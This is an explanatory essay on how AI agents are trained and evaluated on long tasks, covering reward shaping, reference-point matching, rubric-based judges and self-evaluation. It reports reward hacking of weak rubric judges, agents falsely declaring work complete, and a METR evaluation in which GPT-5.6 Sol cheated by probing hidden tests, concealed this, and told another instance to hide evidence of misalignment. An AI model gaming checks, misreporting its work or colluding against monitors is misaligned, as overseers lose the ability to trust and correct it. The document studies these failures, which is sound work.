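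They tested the scores by having a model attempt each task eight times and choosing the highest-scoring attempt. The tasks came from BFCL-v4, WebShop, AgentDojo (which covers email, banking and travel) and the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers. The table shows the average percentage success rate across the four benchmarks.

| Way of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
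|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Single attempt, always taking the likeliest token | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Best score based on the model's confidence | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

All of the gain over the single attempt came from WebShop and the airline tasks. Progress advantage equalled the single attempt on BFCL-v4 and did worse on AgentDojo. The figures are also optimistic, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, because they tried 25 ways of combining the token scores and report the best one for each model and benchmark. When they used one combination throughout, chosen from the same results, progress advantage still had the best average rank of eight methods, but its lead shrank.

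Progress advantage was also tested as a way to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. The measure was the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, the result was between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models, usually better than asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the attempts. But there were only 50 tasks, and one model had solved just six of them, so the margin of error on its result ran from 0.44 to 0.96. On retail tasks, Sonnet predicted success much better than progress advantage did for three of the four models.

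In the airline tasks, successful attempts scored higher than failed ones from the beginning. In the retail tasks, the two groups had similar scores until near the end, so the score would have given little early warning that an attempt was failing.

The formula is exact only if RL has reached the best policy for its penalised objective. If training in the file-editing example had stopped when the agent ran the tests 60% of the time, the two scores would differ by 0.08 instead of 0.40. An action that RL never tried may keep nearly its original probability, and so score near zero, even if it would have been the best choice. Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to the optimum but acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this.

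Many developers also leave out the KL penalty and rely on clipping. Oh and colleagues argue that the method still applies, because if clipping keeps the ratio π/π_ref within a small distance ε of 1, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. But clipping usually compares the model with a recent version of itself, so the total change over hundreds of updates can be much larger. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities follow the exponential formula.

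Using the wrong reference copy causes another error. Companies rarely release the copy from just before RL, so for most models Oh and colleagues used the base model, which makes the ratio include the effects of instruction tuning. To measure this error, they trained a small model on the puzzle game Sokoban and chose one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat random choice by 4.1 percentage points with the base model. Using a reference made by averaging the parameters of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In a second game, where moves sometimes went wrong by chance, all three references gave similar gains over random choice, far smaller than the gain from a perfect choice.

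### Potential-based shaping

A developer who knows roughly what progress looks like could simply reward it, but the agent might then collect these rewards instead of finishing the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of added reward avoids this. It gives each state *s* of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

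γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

With γ = 1, an attempt that passes through states with potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1 earns added rewards of 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the final potential minus the initial one. An agent that loops back to the same state therefore gains no added reward. For example, if it goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and back, it earns 0.3 and then loses 0.3.

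Suppose the developer instead gives a reward of 0.3 each time the agent gets a failing test to pass. The agent can break the program, repair it and collect the reward again. Ten rounds yield 3, which is more than the 1 for finishing the task. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this, but the agent may still get more reward by collecting easy milestones than by attempting the whole task.

Over an attempt of *T* steps, the added rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The agent can't change the starting potential, Φ(s_0). If every possible ending has a potential of 0, all attempts from the same start receive the same total addition, so the policy that was best before is still best. An attempt that reaches 0.6 and then fails loses that 0.6 on its last step. In the example above, success ends at 1, so if every failure ends at 0, the additions sum to a second copy of the outcome reward, which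 doesn't change the best policy either.

Shaping can also help only so much, because it takes back the rewards it gives for progress by the end of the attempt. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the end of every attempt, ordinary GRPO gains nothing from shaping, because it gives each attempt a single score and shaping changes every score by the same amount. Scoring each step by all the rewards that follow it doesn't solve this, because in a failed attempt the additions after a potential of 0.3 always sum to −0.3, whether the next step leads forwards or backwards. For a forward step to get credit from shaping, its score has to count nearby rewards more than distant ones.

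Zhao and colleagues did this when they used potentials from their World Potential Model. Their formula has an extra parameter ρ that reduces the weight of later rewards. When ρ is 1, only the potentials at the current step and at the end affect a step's score. When ρ is below 1, the states in between count too, and nearer ones count more. Setting ρ below 1 gives failed attempts credit for progress, but the discount on later rewards then no longer matches the γ in the shaping formula, so the 1999 proof doesn't cover this case. Their method also discourages stalling. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at a potential of 0.6 loses 0.006 per step.

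The proof also doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on how good the potentials are. The ideal potential is the true chance of success from each state. With γ = 1, the added reward is then the change in value that critics and replayed continuations are used to estimate. A poor potential, such as the number of lines in a program, would mislead the agent until it had learned from enough final results.

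### Matching a reference solution

When a developer has one good solution to a task, the solution's intermediate results can serve as milestones. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list these results, which they call reasoning points. Another model then checks which points appear in each new attempt.

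In one of their synthetic problems, the task is to find the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest. In the reference solution, there are 4 eagles in Pine Ridge and therefore 8 in Beverly Forest, for a total of 8 adult animals there. These three results and the final answer in the required format are worth one point each. During RL, the method splits an attempt into segments, usually four of equal length, and counts the points that have appeared by the end of each. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count. If the model finds the 4 eagles in the first segment, nothing new in the second, and the 8 eagles and the total in the third, then gives the final answer in the fourth, the rewards are 1, 0, 2 and 1.

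A model may reach a later result without stating every earlier one. Fu and colleagues therefore record which points depend on which, and count an earlier point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. They call this shortcutting. Reaching the final answer therefore earns every point, however the attempt got there. They proved that if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under this rule are the same as under an outcome reward.

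Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets a failed attempt keep its points. This allows a model to learn from tasks it has never solved, but it also makes the proof's condition matter. Suppose one approach succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise reaches no points, while a second never succeeds but always reaches 90% of the points. With each reward scaled to a maximum of 1, the first earns 0.4 on average and the second 0.9. Adding the outcome reward, as Fu and colleagues did in most experiments, raises the first approach's average to 0.8, which is still below the second's.

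They trained Qwen3-1.7B on such synthetic problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations. The table shows success rates in per cent after the same number of training tokens.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points, one score per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

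Scoring segments separately didn't improve the success rate on the shortest problems but more than doubled it on the longest. Rewarding segments for being correct worked poorly. Training with only those separate scores, and no outcome reward, gave a success rate of just 6.3% on the longest problems, partly because the model also had to learn to present its answer properly within the length limit.

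Fu and colleagues then tried 382 of the hard mathematics problems that Qu and colleagues had collected for POPE. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had almost never solved these. They trained it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt and tested it with about 16,000. Ordinary GRPO left the success rate unchanged at 0.4%, POPE raised it to 1.2%, and point matching raised it to 3.5%. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 14.8% after point matching and 6.3% after POPE. The advantage was less clear on more ordinary problems, where point matching scored higher than GRPO on the HMMT 2025 competition (37.9% against 35.4%) but lower on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%).

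A good attempt that takes a different path from the reference solution may get little useful feedback. If it reaches the answer, shortcutting gives it full credit, but nearly all of that credit goes to the last segment, even if the important idea came in the first. If it stops just short of the answer, it may get no credit, just like an attempt that made no progress. The instructions for writing the points make this more likely, because they require each point to test whether another solution follows the reference path.

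The mathematics experiments also depart from the proof. Under the instructions for recording dependencies, a final answer cannot replace specific derivations or case analyses, so a correct solution by another route can lose some points. When the points had to appear in exactly the same order as in the reference, the model solved only 3.2% of the hard problems with eight attempts, compared with 14.8% under the normal rule.

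Checking the points takes another model, which makes mistakes. Fu and colleagues tested this judge by giving the model in training longer and longer openings of the reference solution and comparing the judge's count of points with how often the model then succeeded. Requiring the judge to quote the passage that supports each decision raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.77 to 0.86. But the judge has to ignore whether the reasoning behind a result is sound, so a model could earn points for lucky guesses. In training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model did tend to guess the answer early and stop.

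### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Much useful work has no reference solution, but an expert may still be able to write a rubric, a list of what good work should contain or avoid. A judge model decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the work handles correctly. Suppose the rubric for a medical answer gives a weight of 3 to the right dose, 2 to a warning about side effects, and −1 to an invented reference. An answer that gives the right dose but omits the warning earns 3 points for the dose and 1 for not inventing a reference, so it scores (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67.

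A model trained this way can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A bias can favour long answers, for example, or answers that claim to be correct. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checked for exploitation by grading the model's answers every 20 updates with both the training judge and a stronger one. If one judge always scores higher by the same amount, the two scores still rise and fall together. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

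Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using either OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini or its stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three newer models from different companies checked the results but did not influence training.

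With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the model had newly earned credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table shows this share.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
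| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was unearned. This hurt the quality of the answers, as measured by HealthBench, an independent medical test. The HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, it was still rising at the end of training. Larger models exploited the weak judge at about the same rate.

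Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the exact point.

A better judge can't correct a poor rubric. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, models grading with the rubrics rated its new answers higher than its answers from before training, while models comparing overall quality without the rubrics rated the earlier answers higher. The rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

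Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. Within each run, a measure based on this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. When the model was trained with the weak judge, both the measure and the panel's score stopped improving partway through, while the weak judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

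Another sign of exploitation is that scores become identical. In a training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model learned to earn credit by claiming that its answer was correct. After 600 updates, in 41.2% of groups, all eight answers got full credit, so the rubric score gave GRPO no training signal in those groups. The researchers revised the judge's instructions to require a supporting quotation for each criterion about content and to give no credit just for claiming to be correct.

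These measurements come from single answers, and longer work is harder to judge. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a model that writes long research reports, found that judges agreed least, with each other and with human experts, on criteria they had marked "partially satisfied", so the developers reduced the reward for each criterion to two values. This makes the score less noisy but discards information about partial progress.

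A judge often has to rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge may approve a failed attempt because the agent describes it fluently. It proposes automatically revising the rubric until the judge's verdicts match the known outcomes of a small set of attempts.

*TRCA* (2026) uses no judge during training. A language model writes criteria in advance for each type of task, and each action earns credit for revealing relevant information or completing a subgoal. The agent therefore can't learn to persuade a judge, but the criteria have to cover the kinds of progress that will turn out to be useful.

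The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model before and after RL | Both copies of the model and their token probabilities | One pass through each copy per attempt | RL was far from its optimum, the reference copy is wrong, or RL never tried the action |
| Potential-based shaping | A potential for every state | Little if a program can compute it, otherwise a model call at each step | The potential ignores what matters, or repayment cancels the credit for a failed attempt |
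| Progressive point matching | One good solution per task and a judge model | A list of points for each task, then a judge call for each segment | Nobody has a solution, or a promising attempt takes another path and fails |
| Rubric with a model judge | Written criteria and a judge that can apply them | Writing the criteria, then judge calls for every attempt | The model exploits the judge's mistakes, or the rubric leaves out part of what makes work good |

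## Where models misjudge their own unfinished work

An agent that is trying to make a program faster has to decide whether its idea is worth pursuing, notice when a measurement is wrong, estimate how many more experiments it needs, and recognise when the result is good enough to hand in. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, though people often group them all together as judging progress.

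### Noticing an error

METR watched agents try to speed up a program in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR started six models from a version from March 2026, which people had already optimised heavily, and allowed up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating the model.

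GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make the training faster, but careful checks showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

Random variation in timing can easily look like a gain this small. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference and times each one once, with timings that vary randomly by a standard deviation of 0.5%. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 1.25% faster, which is more than GPT-5.5's actual gain. An agent that picks the best timing and doesn't account for how many changes it tried will nearly always appear to find an improvement. Timing the winner 16 more times and averaging those runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.125%, and would add only 16 runs to the original 100.

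A false gain doesn't show whether the model failed to suspect noise or suspected it and handed in the result anyway. This kind of error is also one of the easier ones to catch, because repeating the measurement is enough. Repetition doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood which part of the program counts towards the time, because it will get the same wrong answer each time. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more trouble judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere, and one would expect that weakness to matter most for errors of understanding.

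### Estimating how much work is left

METR also interviewed two of the most active contributors to the speedrun about how much human work each improvement had taken, and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the same thing. According to The Decoder, both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% of speed-up, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

The agreement is encouraging, but the model was looking back at improvements that already existed. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent halfway through a project has to allow for failures it hasn't had yet, and nothing in the unfinished work shows how many there will be.

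If a program has ten bugs and each hides the next, an agent will see only one bug after three repairs and only one after six, so the program looks nearly finished both times. The agent's record of its repairs is a better guide to whether more bugs remain. If each of six repairs has exposed a new bug, and the agent knows nothing else about the program, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 7/8 chance that the next repair will expose another. The rule adds one to the number of times something has happened, adds two to the number of chances it had, and divides the first by the second. An agent loses this evidence if it loses its record when its context fills up.

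The World Potential Model experiments came close to testing such estimates, but the models only had to rank two attempts or choose a milestone from a list. A model that estimated 5 and 10 more steps for two attempts would rank them correctly even if they needed 50 and 100. That is enough for choosing between attempts, but an agent with a fixed budget also has to know whether it can finish either one within that budget.

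### Knowing when the work is done

Some agents in Anthropic's web-application project declared a partly built program complete. How often such a claim is wrong depends on the agent's judgement and on how hard the task is. Suppose an agent notices 60% of its failures and wrongly doubts 10% of its successes. The table shows the results of 100 attempts if the agent claims completion whenever it has no doubts.

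| Success rate | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 50% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 20% | 18 | 32 | 36% |

The agent is equally good at judging its work in all three rows, but its claims become less trustworthy because it fails more often and so misses more failures. For 90% of its claims to be true, it would have to notice 90% of its failures at a success rate of 50%, and 97.5% at a success rate of 20%. An agent's judgement therefore has to improve as its tasks get longer relative to its horizon, just to keep its reports equally reliable.

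An automatic test would settle many of these claims, but a model can pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

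METR's estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

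Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, which is how often the model did what it was asked to do. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which is how often it passed the check. Discarding the five cheating attempts gives two successes out of five, or 40%, but assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. For Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

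METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

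The cheating also makes self-evaluation harder to study, because a false report doesn't always reflect a misjudgement. A model that copies the expected answer out of hidden source code may correctly judge that it hasn't solved the problem and still report that the task is done. METR observed that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. One way to check whether a model misjudged its work is to compare its final report with its written reasoning, which METR was able to read.

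### Deciding what is worth pursuing

METR chooses the problems in its usual benchmark, so the benchmark can't test whether a model chooses good ones. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added work that calls for more judgement.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

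These two statements are hard to reconcile if the bar means usefulness. Both could be true if METR set a lower bar or judged usefulness separately from the overall grade. The account doesn't define the bar or give any scores, so the safest reading is that the designs got better over the year. Citing either statement alone as the result would be a mistake.

To design a useful evaluation, a model needs good ideas and the ability to recognise which of its ideas are good. If each of a model's designs had only a 1% chance of being useful, but the model could reliably recognise the useful ones, writing 100 designs would give it a 63% chance of having a useful one to submit. A weak submission can therefore mean that the model had no good ideas, or that it had good ones but discarded them.

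The other task that Newsroom America describes tests judgement more directly. Models scored existing philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the test has to compare the models' scores with human ones, and people also disagree. Suppose the scores of any two experts have a correlation of 0.6, and their disagreements are random. A model whose scores matched the experts' shared opinion perfectly would then have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with any single expert. We can't tell whether the models were slightly or much worse than people without knowing how closely METR's human scorers agreed with one another.

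Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That seems right, because a change in the reviewers, or in what they already know about the problem, could shift the scores as much as a new model does.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering on the research questions they were given, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the resulting papers. Those researchers know better than almost anyone what a useful answer would look like, though they may also prefer their own approach, and two cases are too few to give a failure rate. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that humans remain central to its research even though agents now do many tasks by themselves.

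In the speedrun, too, the agents were better at carrying out ideas than at having original ones. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, but thought many weren't very original, though he praised a clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

None of this shows how well the models judged their own work. A rejected paper means the research fell short, but it is evidence of poor self-evaluation only if the agent predicted acceptance. To measure self-evaluation, a researcher would have to ask the agent how likely acceptance is before anyone reviews the paper, then compare many such forecasts with the reviewers' decisions.

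### Why this judgement is hard to teach

To train a model to judge partial progress, a developer needs examples of unfinished work labeled with the correct verdict. If the work is a program with good tests, the developer can get the verdict by replaying the rest of the attempt. The verdict on a research direction may take months or years, and nobody will learn it if everyone abandons the direction.

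The result of a long project may be out of date by the time it arrives, because the chance of success depends on which agent continues the work. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that the press reported in November 2026, the best model's horizon would triple during a six-month project. Suppose a developer's old agent succeeded 50% of the time with a simple design and 20% with an ambitious one, while its new agent would succeed 60% of the time with the simple design and 80% with the ambitious one. A judge trained on the old agent's results would steer the new agent towards the simple design, lowering its chance of success from 80% to 60%.

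Developers can ask experts to judge unfinished work instead of waiting for the result. This works well when experts can recognise good work early, but some of the most valuable directions look wrong at first. Einstein's special relativity, for example, kept Maxwell's equations and the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, but gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone, which had seemed beyond question. A model trained to match majority expert opinion would learn to mark down such a proposal, along with a far larger number of proposals that really are wrong.

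Model judgments cost much less than expert ones, but a judge that misses the same errors as the model it grades makes training worse in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose 80 out of 100 attempts are sound, 10 contain errors that the judge can detect, and 10 contain errors that neither model can detect. The judge approves 90 attempts, including the 10 with hidden errors. Under GRPO, each approved attempt gets an advantage of +0.1, and each rejected attempt gets −0.9. If training eliminates the detectable errors and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged, about 11% of attempts will contain hidden errors, up from 10%. The judge will then approve every attempt, so every advantage will be zero and the model will learn nothing more from its judgments.

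### Rewarding success on longer tasks

In the online debate about long-horizon training, some hoped that training models on very hard theorems would also teach them to judge unfinished work, because a reward for the finished proof would reinforce the choice of lemmas that led to it. A developer would need a way to check the proof, but wouldn't have to label unfinished work or have a theory of what makes a lemma promising.

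One participant in the debate expected companies to work towards such tasks gradually, by doubling both the number and the average length of their training tasks every six months. At that rate, they would need nearly three years to get from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a year.

The sceptic who doubted that gradually lengthening tasks would keep working also argued that a language model represents a problem as an overlap of patterns it has already learned, while a hard project requires building a new picture of the problem and thinking with it. On this view, RL would almost never find such a different way of representing a problem by chance. The growth in time horizons since then shows that any such limit isn't low for work that a program can check. It is much weaker evidence about research judgement, where the models METR tested still fell short.

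Sol's behaviour raises a more immediate problem, which is that an agent rewarded for passing hidden tests on a long task can also succeed by finding out what is in them. Training would then teach it to judge how close it is to passing, which matches real progress only when the tests are sound. On longer tasks, the agent has more time to look for weaknesses, and there are more places where the developer may have left one. Training may not be the only cause of such behaviour, since METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often models cheat.

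### Drawing out and calibrating what the model knows

A model may have more information about its chances of success than it uses. Base models can be well calibrated on short answers, and the models in the World Potential Model study could usually identify from a prompt alone which of two attempts was further along. A developer could ask an agent for its chance of success every hour, record the answers, and compare them with the final results. If the agent succeeds only 60% of the time when it gives a 90% chance, the developer can replace later estimates of 90% with 60%. This takes few resources, doesn't change the agent's parameters, and requires only one judgment of success or failure per attempt.

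The correction makes the agent's confidence accurate on average, but it doesn't help distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. If the agent was 90% sure of both, both will now get 60%. The Brier score, which SCALE used to weigh its critic's predictions, also reflects how well forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 90% for half of the attempts and 10% for the rest, and the two groups succeed at those rates. Both forecasters are equally well calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09 (lower is better). Only the second forecaster would help an agent decide which attempt to abandon.

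Calibration also requires results, which a developer can collect by the thous

and for one-hour programming tasks. The correction learned from those tasks may not hold for month-long projects, where there are few results to check it against. Drawing out existing knowledge is therefore most promising where people have left many records of similar work, and least promising for a research direction nobody has tried.

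### Using a separate judge

A separate judge can read the task without the worker's assumptions, run the program itself, and use tests the worker has never seen. METR's checks on Sol, for example, identified attempts that would otherwise have counted as successes. The experiments with rubrics showed that a better judge also makes a large difference in training.

Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If they all learned from similar text and miss the same 20%, the second and third add nothing. Choosing models from different companies may help, but their training data overlap. Human experts are more independent, but they would need a lot of time to review the equivalent of several weeks of an agent's work. Some of the mistakes may also be too subtle for them.

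A worker might also try to influence its judge. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developer's intentions. A judge that is another copy of the same model could receive the same kind of instruction.

A fall in the number of detected problems can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so obviously, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The same applies to training a model against a judge of partial progress. When the judge finds fewer mistakes, the model may have improved or may be making mistakes that the judge can't find,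 and distinguishing the two requires evidence that doesn't come from the judge.

### Giving models control over what they explore

The most radical proposal is to change how a model learns from the beginning. A 2026 essay argues that training mainly improves the abilities a model uses to produce rewarded behaviour. If someone else always chooses the problem, the model practises solving problems but not choosing them. The essay calls the missing ability "taste", meaning judgment about whether long, uncertain projects will succeed.

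The essay's clearest illustration is an experiment by Held and Hein, who raised pairs of kittens with matched visual experience. One kitten in each pair walked around a chamber while a small gondola carried the other. The kittens that walked developed normal coordination, but those that rode didn't stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface and didn't avoid visible drops. The essay also cites research by Kapur, in which students who first struggled with a problem and failed to solve it did better on new kinds of problem later than students who heard the explanation first.

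Pretraining resembles the ride in the gondola. The model predicts text written by people, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. It acts only in later training, and the essay argues that by then much of its network is committed to prediction and hard to reshape. The essay therefore proposes giving models as much control as possible over their own learning, as early as possible. A model might choose a question, design an experiment and learn from the result, like a child who picks her own science project. An external reward would still keep the model's judgement tied to reality, but wouldn't have to score every choice.

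The argument explains why models could be good at carrying out research but poor at choosing it, which matches the results from METR and from Kirgis and colleagues. But the fact that research directions rarely get clear verdicts would explain the same pattern, without any lasting damage from pretraining. The essay's case is also weakened by the unpublished experiments it describes, in which models with later training could recognise their own writing and steer it over long stretches, while base models behaved very differently, even though the later training had barely changed the models' parameters. If such a small change can produce new behaviour like this, it may not be too late to teach taste after pretraining.

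The active kitten also saw the effect of each movement at once. A young researcher, human or artificial, may wait a long time to learn whether a research question was a good choice. Letting a model choose its own questions therefore doesn't remove the shortage of feedback.

A model's misjudgments can also keep it from getting the evidence that would correct them. Suppose a model correctly believes that one direction succeeds 30% of the time, but believes that another succeeds 10% of the time when the real figure is 60%. If it always explores the direction that looks best, it will never try the second one and discover its mistake. A developer could make it occasionally try directions that look unpromising, but when each trial is a project of several months, correcting even one wrong belief takes a long time.

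The essay acknowledges severe technical problems, including how to design a curriculum that the model can usefully choose from and how to keep abstract ideas tied to reality when nothing outside the model can verify them. Another problem is that a model early in training can barely solve a primary-school word problem, so it would have little basis for deciding which question to study next. Bansal and colleagues found that RL can work surprisingly early in a small model's training, but they gave the model mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.
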